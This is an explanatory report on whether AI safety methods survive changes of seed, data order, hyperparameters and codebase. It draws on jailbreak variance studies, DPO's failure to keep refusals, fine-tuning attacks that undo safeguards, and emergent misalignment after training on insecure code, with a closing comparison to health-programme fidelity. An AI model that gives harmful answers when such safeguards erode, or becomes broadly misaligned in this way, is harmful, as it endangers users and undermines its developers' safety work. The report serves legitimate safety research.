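# Do AI safety methods with a clear rationale survive changes of seed, data order and hyperparameters?

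## What counts as a rationale, an implementation detail and a surviving result

An AI safety method changes how developers train or run an AI system so that it behaves better, for example by refusing to help build a weapon or by no longer flattering its users. Most such methods now apply to large language models, which learn from text by adjusting billions of numbers called weights. Some methods come with a rationale, a stated account of what in the model produces the behaviour and how the method changes it. Others are ad hoc, meaning that people keep them because they scored well, but nobody has an account that predicts when they will work. It seems natural to trust a method more if it has a rationale. The question is whether such methods are more likely to keep working when somebody else trains the model with different random numbers, different software or a different starting model.

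The safeguard RepNoise pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise, so that an attacker who retrains the model should find little to recover. It passed its original tests, in which the attacker's examples always came in the same order. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, shuffled the examples, and at some settings the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no safeguard. The order of the examples is an implementation detail, meaning a choice that the rationale does not mention, but it affected whether the safeguard worked.

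### Where chance and choice enter training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Midtraining has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more code, mathematics and instructions in the data. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then shifts the model towards the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning often follows, rewarding answers that pass some check.

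The training stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of fully open models, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining and another 50 to 100 billion of long documents. Training the larger model took about 47 days for those stages and about nine for post-training, which is where most safety training happens.

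A seed is the number that determines a training run's random choices, which differ by stage. A pretraining seed usually sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. A post-training run starts with the weights from the previous stage, so its seed may set only the order of the examples.

Developers also choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Ettinger and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning at four learning rates and chose among the results, because the theory of post-training is "less developed" and good settings have to be found by experiment. Data order can be a choice too. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), the developers of the earlier OLMo 2 models tried several orders in midtraining, kept one for the smallest model and merged several runs for the larger ones. Trainer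 code, the software that feeds in examples and updates the weights, varies in small ways, such as which words of an example count towards the training score. Hardware also introduces variation, because chips add up long lists of rounded numbers in an order that can change from run to run, and the tiny differences compound.

The sources of randomness in training overlap. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) trained image generators while varying one source at a time. The standard deviation of the quality score was 0.34 when only the noise injected at each training step varied, 0.29 when only the starting weights varied and 0.22 when only the data order varied. If these sources were independent, varying all three together would give 0.50, but it gave 0.44. Starting weights and data order also mattered about equally in the small models of *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on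 Unseen Data?* (2025), but only on unfamiliar kinds of data, while accuracy on ordinary test data stayed the same. This is a problem for safety work, which is mostly concerned with unfamiliar cases.

A difference between models can also stay hidden until a later stage of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their final 500 million tokens, which were web text in one branch and safety text in the other. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the safety branch did not refuse consistently more than the web branch, but identical preference training then reduced its refusal less.

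### Four strengths of rationale

"It has a rationale" covers everything from a hunch to a proof. It helps to separate four strengths:

1. A plausible story. Attention, the step in which a model weighs up earlier words, might cope better with long texts if the weightings no longer had to sum to one.
2. A loss function derived from an argument. (The loss is the number that training drives down.) Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses a loss that falls as the model favours the preferred answer over the rejected one.
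3. A verified mechanism, where researchers have observed the claimed internal change in the trained model and shown that it causes the effect. One team traced a failure of DPO to pairs of answers that the model represents too similarly, took those pairs out, and largely cured the failure.
4. A guarantee by construction. If a network's starting weights come from a fixed formula, no seed can change them.

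A method's rationale can be sound even when the trained model doesn't behave as the rationale predicts. The general reason, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

DPO is a good place to watch this happen. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The loss depends on the margin

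ln π(preferred|x) − ln π(rejected|x)

and falls as the margin grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two terms start at −2 and −3 and end at −5 and −9. The margin has gone from 1 to 4, so training has succeeded by its own measure. The preferred answer is now about twenty times less likely than before, and the lost probability has gone to some third answer that nobody asked for.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found this in practice. When they used DPO to train Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They attributed this to training pairs whose two answers have similar representations inside the model. To find these pairs, they scored each one by H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖², where H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal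 vectors over the preferred and the rejected answer. Filtering out high-scoring pairs prevented the collapse, and worked better than the usual remedy of adding a fine-tuning term to the loss. This is about as good as verification gets at the moment, although the verified explanation covers only why DPO fails and not yet why it works when it does.

Guarantees of reproducibility are narrow. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes a small medical network with formula-based starting weights, a fixed data order and deterministic operations, and repeat runs of it match to the last bit. Its scores still varied with which part of the data it trained on. The guarantee covers only repetition, so every run could make the same mistakes.

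### A model of results

To say whether a method survived, one has to separate its effect from everything else that moved. A simple model does this:

result = average + method effect + implementation effect + method-by-implementation interaction + run noise

The method effect is how far a method's average result across all implementations is above or below the average of everything tested. The implementation effect is how much a codebase or setting shifts the results of all methods alike. The interaction is what one method gains or loses in a particular implementation beyond those two effects. Run noise is the variation that remains when only the seed changes.

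This invented example gives the percentage of harmful requests refused with plain safety training and with a new method, in two codebases with three seeds each.

| Method | Codebase | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | First | 61 | 57 | 62 | 60 |
| New method | First | 84 | 79 | 77 | 80 |
| Plain training | Second | 61 | 66 | 65 | 64 |
| New method | Second | 75 | 69 | 60 | 68 |

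All twelve runs average 68. The new method averages 74 and plain training 62, so the method effects are +6 and −6. The first codebase averages 70 and the second 66, so the implementation effects are +2 and −2. Adding the effects for the new method and the second codebase to the overall average gives an expected score of 68 + 6 − 2 = 72. The three runs with that combination average 68, so the interaction is −4. The last of those runs scored 60, which is 8 below their average, so its run noise is −8.

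Someone working only in the first codebase would see a gain of 20 points and publish it. In the second codebase the gain is 4 points with a standard error of about 4.6, so the true gain there could easily be zero. The drop from 20 to 4 is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. Reporting only the overall gain of 12 points would hide this difference between the codebases.

An effect survives if it keeps its direction and a useful share of its size when implementation details change. The invented method keeps a fifth, which few people would call useful. There is no natural threshold, so a tester should fix one in advance. A surviving method might average 76 against 64 in the first codebase and 72 against 60 in the second. Both methods score 4 points lower in the second codebase, but the gain stays at 12. A tester should therefore look for a method effect that is large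 compared with both the interaction and the noise, even if the implementation effect is also large.

Seed noise alone can reverse a comparison between two methods. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with the paper's own safeguard, BECON, after an attacker has retrained the model for 20 passes through the data. On the first seed, RepNoise won by 15.7 to 27.5 (lower is safer). On the other two, it scored 44.4 and 36.9 while BECON stayed at 24.6, so a test on the first seed alone would have picked the wrong winner. The standard deviations were 14.8 for RepNoise and 1.7 for BECON, which shows that run noise can differ in size between methods, a possibility the model above leaves out. For a safeguard, the spread matters as much as the mean because an attacker can try again.

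### Three things people call replication

Exact repetition uses the same seed, code and data. It catches bookkeeping errors, but it is hard to achieve. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took a released model with a billion weights and pretrained it twice more from its own seed, with identical starting weights and data order. They gave every model the same safety training and recorded how often each of 3,212 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a refusal, succeeded. Jailbreak success rates correlated at 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run. The correlation was 0.814 between runs with different seeds and only slightly higher, at 0.844, between separate runs from the same seed.

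Dufour and colleagues found less variation in image generators than Chang and colleagues did. Retraining with every seed fixed changed the weights by 5 or 6%, but the quality score hardly changed. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Dufour and colleagues tracked one overall score, which can average out differences that Chang and colleagues could see by tracking thousands of prompts separately.

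Repeating the recipe with a new seed measures run noise, but it takes more than a couple of runs. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) trained a small Turkish language model on identical data with three seeds and counted 3, 9 and 18 failures in 50 trials of one behavioural check. It concluded: "Two seeds cannot separate a recipe from a lottery at this scale". The seed also has to change what it is supposed to vary. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed changed the starting weights but not the data shuffle, so all three runs saw the data in the same order, and the reported spread is probably too small.

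The most demanding kind is moving the idea to a new codebase or base model, which is the only way to see the interaction. Researchers then have to decide what must stay the same for it to count as the same method. Health researchers face this decision constantly. They distinguish an intervention's core function, the part that its theory credits with the effect, from its form, the way it is carried out.

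Published improvements in machine learning have a poor record of surviving retests. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested dozens of published changes to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. Most gave no improvement. Those that did tended to be small changes or ones developed in the codebase used for the test, which is the pattern we would expect if a change's benefit depends on how it is implemented. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, tested 20 newer changes and estimated noise from three baseline seeds. Six changes looked better than the baseline, but only two still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. One of those two failed at a larger size on all three seeds tried.

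### Why a rationale might help, and why it might not

If a team tries 20 useless variants and tests each independently at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team that keeps the best-scoring variant will often keep one that scored well by luck, and that advantage will not carry over to the next seed. A rationale that leads the team to test one variant instead of 20 removes most of this risk, but only if the team had it before seeing the results.

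A good rationale should also show which details matter. Razin and colleagues' explanation lets people check a new preference dataset for near-identical pairs before training on it, which they couldn't do if they knew only that DPO usually scores well. A rationale can also predict a method's limits. The change that failed in Zhao and colleagues' larger models puts a normalisation step where earlier theory had predicted instability in deep networks, and the failure looked the way the theory describes. They made the connection after seeing the failure, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast, but the theory could have been used to make one.

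However, a researcher can write a plausible rationale for almost any result, including a lucky one, and readers can't easily tell whether it was written before or after the result. When Zhao and colleagues tested the attention rationale in the list above, average accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, though the rationale was about long texts and they trained on short ones. Even a careful derivation is not enough, because the loss only approximates the argument behind it. DPO's loss, for example, trains a model to prefer one answer to another but doesn't require it to keep giving the preferred answer, a requirement any human reader would have taken for granted.

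An ad hoc method can also be trusted if many teams have used it on many base models and it kept working. That is direct evidence of survival, whether or not anyone can explain why the method works. A new method tested with only one seed doesn't have this evidence yet, however good its rationale.

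## How far safety behaviour moves when only the training run changes

Chang and colleagues made the most thorough measurement of how much safety behaviour varies between training runs. Their study compared 150 models, each with a billion parameters (adjustable weights) and the same safety training, to see whether they fail on the same prompts. The measurement of variation between runs comes from a much smaller side experiment, in which they tried to repeat a pretraining run exactly.

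### A twin study with language models

The models started from DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs for comparing training data. It covers 25 data recipes, each a source of text with particular choices about filtering, mixing and removing duplicates. Each recipe has three pretraining runs with different seeds, giving 75 base models. Chang and colleagues put each base model through the same post-training twice, with the same safety examples, and changed only the order of the data.

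They then sampled 20 responses from every model to each of the 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Another model judged whether each response was a refusal. This gave every model a failure profile, which lists how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

The comparison is modelled on studies of human twins. Two models built on the same pretraining run, differing only in their post-training seed, are treated as identical twins. Other pairs share only a data recipe, or not even that. If twins have much more similar profiles than models that share only a recipe, the particular pretraining run must affect the profile beyond the effect of its data.

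Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate, so even two identical models would not have identical profiles. To remove this sampling noise, the team used a standard correction:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the observed correlation between two profiles. The reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂ are how closely each profile would match a second profile of the same model. To estimate them, the team split each model's responses into two halves, correlated the halves and scaled the result up to the full 20 responses. In twelve models from one recipe, the reliabilities were about 0.945. The raw correlation was 0.930 between twins and 0.767 between models from different runs. Dividing by 0.945 gives 0.984 for twins, so they match each other almost as well as a model matches itself, and about 0.81 for models from different runs.

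The table shows the results for all 25 recipes. A near-certain failure is a prompt that a model fails to refuse at least nine times in ten.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Correlation after removing average prompt strength | Near-certain failures that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% |

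Changing the pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the data recipe lowers it by only another 0.032. The three kinds of pair ranked in the same order in every recipe.

Much of the correlation of 0.811 comes from prompts that work on almost every model or on almost none. The middle column removes this shared part. It uses 1,212 prompts that each combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates. For each model, Chang and colleagues estimated the average effect of every template and every request and subtracted both, leaving the model's reaction to particular combinations. On this measure, two runs on the same data agree much less than twins do.

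The template that worked best on one model was also the best on its twin in 67% of pairs, but it was the best on another run of the same recipe in only 27%. This is a problem for anyone who designs a safeguard by studying how one model fails, because some of those failures arise by chance in one pretraining run, and a rationale based on them may not apply to the next run.

The weak effect of data recipes applies only to pretraining data. The team also replaced the safety examples with a similar number from other public sources. Prompt failures in a model trained on the original set and one trained on the new set correlated at only 0.558 when the models shared a pretraining run, and at 0.470 when they did not. The choice of safety examples therefore changed which prompts fail far more than a new pretraining run did. Among models trained on the new set, those from the same pretraining run still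 correlated more strongly than those from separate runs, by 0.178.

The judge overcounted failures to refuse. It put them at 53% of responses, but the figure was 28% after a correction based on human labels. Twins write very similar responses, so a repeated judging error could make them look more alike than they are. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. In their labels, the correlation between twins was 0.156 higher than the correlation between models from separate runs, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. The judge's labels for the same responses gave a difference of 0.203. The effect is real in these models, though the judge's labels may overstate it.

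### Which prompts fail and how often

Pretraining data matters much more for how often a model fails. A data recipe can raise or lower the failure rate on all prompts together, and a correlation does not measure that shift.

Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in models' average failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. With only 25 recipes, the 95% intervals are wide: 12 to 70%, 16 to 59% and 11 to 37%. With a second judge model, the shares were 23%, 49% and 28%, so it is unclear whether the recipe or the pretraining run matters more. On both sets of estimates, though, chance in training (the pretraining run and post-training seed combined) accounts for at least half of the variance.

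The shares were different again for harmless prompts, where refusing is the mistake, with the pretraining run accounting for 72% of the variance and the data recipe for only 12%. A developer who wants to avoid both harmful answers and needless refusals therefore has to account for run-to-run variance in each, and it may be much larger in one than in the other.

Suppose someone wants to know which of two recipes gives safer models and trains one model on each. Average failure rates differ between recipes with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. A single model can miss its recipe's average by about as much. The standard deviation is 2.7 points for the pretraining run and 2.1 for the post-training seed, and independent errors combine as

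√(2.7² + 2.1²) ≈ 3.4.

If noise and real differences are equally large and both follow a bell curve, a comparison gives the wrong order one time in four. Chang and colleagues found that 23.4% of comparisons between single models gave the wrong order, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe. The share was 45% for the closest pairs of recipes and under 1% for the most distant. Averaging three pretraining runs per recipe would reduce the error from 3.4 points to about 2.

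Variation of this size between training runs will hardly ever hide the effect of a safety method that lowers the failure rate by 20 points. But if two methods have been run only once each, a 3-point difference between them is very weak evidence that one is better.

The post-training seed alone can change the result on a single benchmark. To check their own procedure, Chang and colleagues reproduced the post-training of the released one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Refusal rates across three seeds for the DPO stage differed by 2.8 to 7.6 points, depending on the set of prompts, and many papers would report a gain of that size as an improvement.

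### A seed is a poor explanation

The exact reruns were hardly more alike than runs with different seeds, which suggests that the pretraining seed does not cause these differences. After one training step, the weights of the reruns already differed by a few parts in a million, probably because of rounding on the chips. By the end of training, they were about 94% as far apart as the weights of two runs with different seeds.

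The team also trained one model that shared only its starting weights with an earlier run and another that shared only its data order. Pairs with the same starting weights and pairs with the same data order both correlated at 0.822, while pairs with neither in common correlated at 0.823. This comparison uses four base models, and leaving out one at a time gives standard errors of 0.04 to 0.05, so it could have missed a modest effect.

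A new seed seems to be just one of many small disturbances that can make pretraining produce a different model. A rounding error can change the result nearly as much. So a developer can keep the weights of a model that turned out safe, but can't reproduce its behaviour just by recording the seed.

Post-training is more repeatable. Chang and colleagues repeated it for twelve models, using the same seeds but dividing the work among chips differently. The corrected correlation between each model and its repeat was 0.9999. The seed largely determines the result of post-training, probably because post-training is much shorter than pretraining and starts from pretrained weights.

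### Noise in training and noise in testing

Fine-tuning a finished model on harmless data is common and can weaken its safety training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how repeatable the damage is. They took two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on two general instruction datasets without safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

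Harmfulness rose substantially in all four combinations, but the amount varied with the seed. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

The range from 0.73 to 0.82 probably includes some noise from the test. A language model usually picks each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. These scores seem to come from tests at temperature 0.7, where the same model can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. With 440 requests, this randomness alone would typically spread five scores over no more than about 0.05. The training seed therefore probably contributed as well, although this range was the widest of many compared.

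Evaluation noise, the difference between repeated tests of one model, is separate from training noise and has several sources.

One source of variation is decoding, the step in which the model picks its tokens. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five decoding seeds. The judge's label for the response (refusal, partial help or full help) changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, it changed for 5 to 12%, partly because of rounding on the chips and partly because the judge was inconsistent. Labels changed most often in unclear cases. They changed for 89% of the requests about copyright, but for none of the 15 about self-harm.

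The choice of test questions adds more noise, especially when there are few of them. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on mathematics problems with 20 decoding seeds. On tests with 30 or 40 questions, the standard deviation between seeds could reach 15 percentage points. Much of this is due to the tests being short, since a model with a 30% chance of solving each of 30 questions would have a standard deviation of about 8 points by luck alone. Scores also depended on hardware, and the same model's score on one of the short tests varied by up to 8 points across five computer clusters.

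These results are for mathematics, and a safety test with thousands of prompts can be much steadier. In the twin study, sampling new responses would change a model's average failure rate by only about 0.15 points, compared with 2.7 points for a new pretraining run. Researchers can reduce evaluation noise by asking the same model more questions or repeating the same ones, but they need more training runs to reduce training noise.

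Researchers often measure how much results vary when they test the same trained model again, which takes less compute than retraining it. *SHARD* (2026) presents a safety method in which a model learns from its own reworded answers. Retraining every model with several seeds would have cost too much, so the researchers sampled five sets of responses from two trained models, which they acknowledged is no substitute for retraining. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of models and fine-tuning datasets, but its uncertainty estimates also leave out much of the variation between fine-tuning runs. An error bar in a safety paper may therefore show only how repeatable the test was.

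Variation between training runs can be larger than the error from using a limited number of test questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. With 1,000 test questions, the error bar from question sampling was about ±3.4 points. When they trained the same configuration with three seeds, accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They had spent weeks interpreting differences in results between training datasets, and all of those differences were smaller than this 7.7-point gap.

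### Stable directions and unstable sizes

With every seed, the Greek models' typical reasoning text was entirely in Greek, as the training intended. Accuracy and adherence to the requested answer format were only side effects of the training, and the three models failed to follow the format in 10%, 41% and 3% of answers. This suggests that behaviour the training examples demonstrate directly is more repeatable than side effects, although three runs of one configuration are weak evidence for a general rule.

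In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to give short answers without lists or headings, then asked it 8,139 questions about social groups. The accompanying text did not contain the answers, so the correct response was to say that the answer was unknown. Compared with the original model, the share of stereotyped answers rose by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three different seeds. This side effect appeared with every seed, but the largest increase was 2.2 times the smallest.

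Agreement among three seeds is weak evidence, because three random changes would have the same sign one time in four even if the training had no effect. Only the increase of 1.24 points had an interval that excluded zero.

The result is more convincing because Han also trained three control models on the same prompts with the original long answers. Their stereotyped answers fell by 1.17 to 1.30 points. The average difference between the short-answer and long-answer models was 2.07 points, with an interval from 1.02 to 3.22. The form of the training answers therefore probably affects how often the model gives a stereotyped answer, though nobody could predict the size of the effect from a single run.

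Han also tried to find out why. Short answers tend to leave out cautious phrases and clarifying questions, so the model may have been learning to be less cautious, with brevity itself doing no harm. Han tested this by writing short training answers that kept the caution. Across three seeds, the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered anyway changed by −0.64, +1.71 and −2.52 percentage points. These results varied too much to tell which explanation was right. Run-to-run variance can therefore make it hard to check a method's rationale as well as to measure its benefit.

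Training noise was much larger than evaluation noise in this case. Testing the same model twice changed the share of stereotyped answers by 0.01 points and switching to another type of chip changed it by 0.10, while results from the three training seeds differed by up to 0.68. Storing the weights in one compressed four-bit format raised the share by 2.86 points, though another made no clear difference. Han had only one run of each format, but the comparison suggests that a deployment choice can matter more than the training seed.

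Experiments by Fraser and colleagues show how an effect with a stable direction can help to test an explanation. They asked whether fine-tuning weakens safety because of what the new examples contain or because any further training disturbs the model. They had the smaller model answer the questions in both datasets, then trained it on its own answers, again with five seeds. Harmfulness was much lower than after training on the original answers. On one dataset the model became slightly safer after one pass, but it later became slightly less safe than it had been at the start. The content or format of the examples therefore seems to cause most of the loss of safety. This test worked where Han's didn't mainly because the difference was large enough to be clear despite the noise.

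An effect that varies twofold between training runs but keeps the same sign may still be useful if its smallest plausible size is large enough to matter. Anyone relying on a safeguard should plan for that size, since the published figure may come from a lucky run.

### Do larger models vary less?

The twin study covers only small models from one family with one post-training procedure. Chang and colleagues repeated part of it on models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. The gap between twins and models from separate runs was 0.204 and 0.211 respectively, compared with 0.171 at a billion parameters. The gap might be starting to shrink as models get larger, but three sizes on a single data recipe are not enough to tell.

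There is some reason to expect one. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token predictions of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured the gap between two models as

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)),

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s. The gap is zero when the predictions are identical. Early in training the models became more alike, because all of them were learning how common each word is. They then moved apart as they learned to use context, even though every model was getting better at prediction. Later they slowly came together again, and the larger models did so faster. The smallest ended up about as different from each other as they had been at the start.

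Common words dominate this average. On rare words, models were less alike at the end of training than at the start. Jailbreaks are often unusual text, so safety failures may belong to the part of behaviour that converges last, but this is a guess that none of these studies tested.

Other repeated pretraining runs have given mixed results. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) trained the models that Fehlauer and colleagues used, and found that training was highly consistent across the 50 runs, apart from a few outliers. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when they all saw the data in the same order.

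*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether 3-billion-parameter models benefit from starting their training on an artificial language of matched brackets. In three pairs of models, one pair per seed, the gain on ordinary tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Because the grammar effect changed sign between seeds while the gain on ordinary tasks stayed stable in the same models, model size alone does not determine whether a result is stable.

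Pretraining soon takes too much compute to repeat. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) uses ten models with 7 billion parameters that differ only in their starting weights, but it compares them on general benchmarks, not safety. Chang and colleagues estimate that one such run takes about 15,000 hours on a single high-end chip.

Fine-tuning takes less compute to repeat. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated it in open models with up to 671 billion parameters to study emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned each of 12 models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two seeds. They scored answers to 240 prompts from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned.

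The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code copy scored. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Parameters | One seed | Other seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

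Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed a significant effect with both seeds. Three others showed it with only one seed, so whether a single-run study found a significant effect in them would have depended on the seed. The effect had the same direction throughout the table, partly because the table includes only models with at least one significant result. Its size varied even in the largest chat model, where one seed produced an effect almost one and a half times as large as the other.

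Schreiber and Goldstein also tested stopping the training early. The models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, so an early stop should keep the skill and avoid the harm. In all seven runs with a significant effect, the researchers found a stopping point before the misalignment appeared, and the models had by then learned 93% of the task on average. But the right stopping point varied between runs. In Qwen3-235B, the last safe point they found was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a developer who reused step 24 from the first run in the second would have stopped too late.

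## Health programmes: keeping to the protocol, adapting it, and whether theory helps

Health researchers have argued for decades about how to reuse a successful programme in a new place. When a parenting course that worked in one city is introduced in another, different staff teach it to different families, perhaps in another language. Someone has to decide how much of the course may change.

Implementation science is the study of how to get proven treatments and programmes into everyday use. *The Value Equation* (von Thiele Schwarz, Aarons and Hasson, 2019) describes its goal as closing the gap between what works in rigorous trials and what clinics do. Fidelity is how closely staff follow a programme's original design. An adaptation is a deliberate change to suit a new setting. Staff can also drift from the protocol without anyone deciding to change it, for example by letting sessions get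 shorter.

People who use tested programmes often change them. *Novel Programs, International Adoptions, or Contextual Adaptations?* (Sundell, Beelmann and colleagues, 2015) cites surveys in which 44 to 88% of users had done so. Among people who reported altering violence and delinquency programmes in Pennsylvania, 43% had changed the procedures, 42% had changed the amount delivered, and 22% had made cultural changes.

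### The case for the protocol and the case for change

Suppose a ten-session parenting course has no effect in a new town, and the records show that most families came to only three sessions. The course may be useless, or it may work well for families who get all of it. Pérez, Van der Stuyft and colleagues (2016) call the first possibility intervention failure and the second implementation failure in *A modified theoretical framework to assess implementation fidelity*. Researchers who mistake poor delivery for a bad programme make a type III error, and without attendance records they would not know to suspect it. Avoiding this error is the main scientific argument for fidelity. The ethical argument is that patients who agree to a proven treatment should get that treatment, not a variation on it.

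Studies in several fields have found better results where staff kept closer to the protocol. Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues accept this evidence but add that it holds "at least in comparison to drift", so it is less informative about careful adaptation. Clinics that follow a protocol closely may also have better staff and more settled patients, so some of the benefit may not come from fidelity.

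One adaptation that went wrong was the Swedish version of the Strengthening Families Program, an American course for parents and their children. A team changed its setting, length, group format and content to fit Sweden, and in a randomised trial the new version did no better than ordinary services. *Exploring Cultural Adaptations* (2025), a review of programmes for adolescents, reports that the course had moved into schools and parents were barely involved. An earlier review of family programmes found that cultural changes kept more families attending but reduced the benefit.

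People who favour adaptation reply that the protocol was made for a particular setting. Trials often exclude patients with more than one illness, but ordinary clinics see them all the time. A therapist who treats these patients is already using the protocol on people unlike those it was tested on.

Adaptations can also be harmless. Sundell and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which cognitive behavioural therapy worked as well over the internet as face to face. In another study, therapists treating post-traumatic stress could vary the number of sessions and add sessions on managing stress. Some of the therapists were less experienced than those in earlier trials, but the results were about as good.

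Several American programmes for preventing youth crime, including Functional Family Therapy and Multisystemic Therapy, were not effective in British tests. *Preventing Youth Crime and Violence* (2026) lists several plausible reasons, including clumsy adaptation and poor fidelity, so both those who favour keeping to the protocol and those who favour adapting it can cite these failures. It also mentions that ordinary British services may be better than American ones. In that case, a programme could help families as much as it did in America and still show no advantage over the control group.

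Two meta-analyses show that culturally adapted programmes work, but neither shows whether the adapting helped. Researchers usually express a programme's benefit as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the average results of two groups divided by the standard deviation of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Assessing the efficacy of a culturally adapted cognitive behavioural internet-delivered treatment* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies of culturally adapted programmes with an average effect of 0.45, and a more recent one with 0.67. The first compared adapted programmes with control groups, and the second compared them with a mixture of control groups and unadapted treatments. To show that the adapting helped, researchers need to run the original version alongside the adapted one in the same population.

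Such comparisons are rare. In one that Sundell and colleagues describe, researchers took a programme on sexual risk for urban teenagers and gave rural teenagers either the original or an adapted version. The original did better, mainly on attitudes to condoms, but neither version had a significant effect on behaviour. *The methods and outcomes of cultural adaptations of psychological treatments* scores depression treatments by how much they had been adapted. The scores did not correlate with the treatments' effects, though there were few studies to compare. In *Treating Child Disruptive Behavior in High-Risk Families*, a therapy for parents and young children worked in a new country with little change beyond translation.

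### Imported, adapted and home-made programmes

Sundell and colleagues tried to settle the question with more data from two existing collections of studies, one of programmes for children and teenagers in German-speaking countries and one of all kinds of psychological and social programmes in Sweden. They sorted the programmes by origin and counted a programme as adopted if the published report described it as imported with at most marginal changes. The table gives average effect sizes with their 95% margins of error, and the number of comparisons in brackets.

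| Origin of the programme | German-speaking countries | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Made locally | 0.27 ± 0.05 (116) | 0.43 ± 0.08 (96) |
| Adopted from abroad unchanged | 0.16 ± 0.13 (17) | 0.26 ± 0.16 (32) |
| Adapted from abroad | 0.17 ± 0.10 (25) | 0.54 ± 0.26 (11) |

Unchanged imports come last in both columns, though they still did some good. In the German-speaking countries, adapting an import made practically no difference. In Sweden, adapted programmes did twice as well as unchanged ones, but only 11 programmes were adapted. The difference is 0.28, with a range of about −0.03 to 0.59 when the two margins of error are combined. Among Swedish studies with more than 50 participants, only seven adapted programmes remained, and their average effect fell to 0.37.

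Locally made programmes did well in both collections, but a programme's inventor often helps to run its trial. The inventor may supervise staff more carefully than a stranger would, or may have an interest in a good result. Sundell and colleagues could not separate these explanations from a better local fit because, to their knowledge, no original developer had ever run a study of an adapted version.

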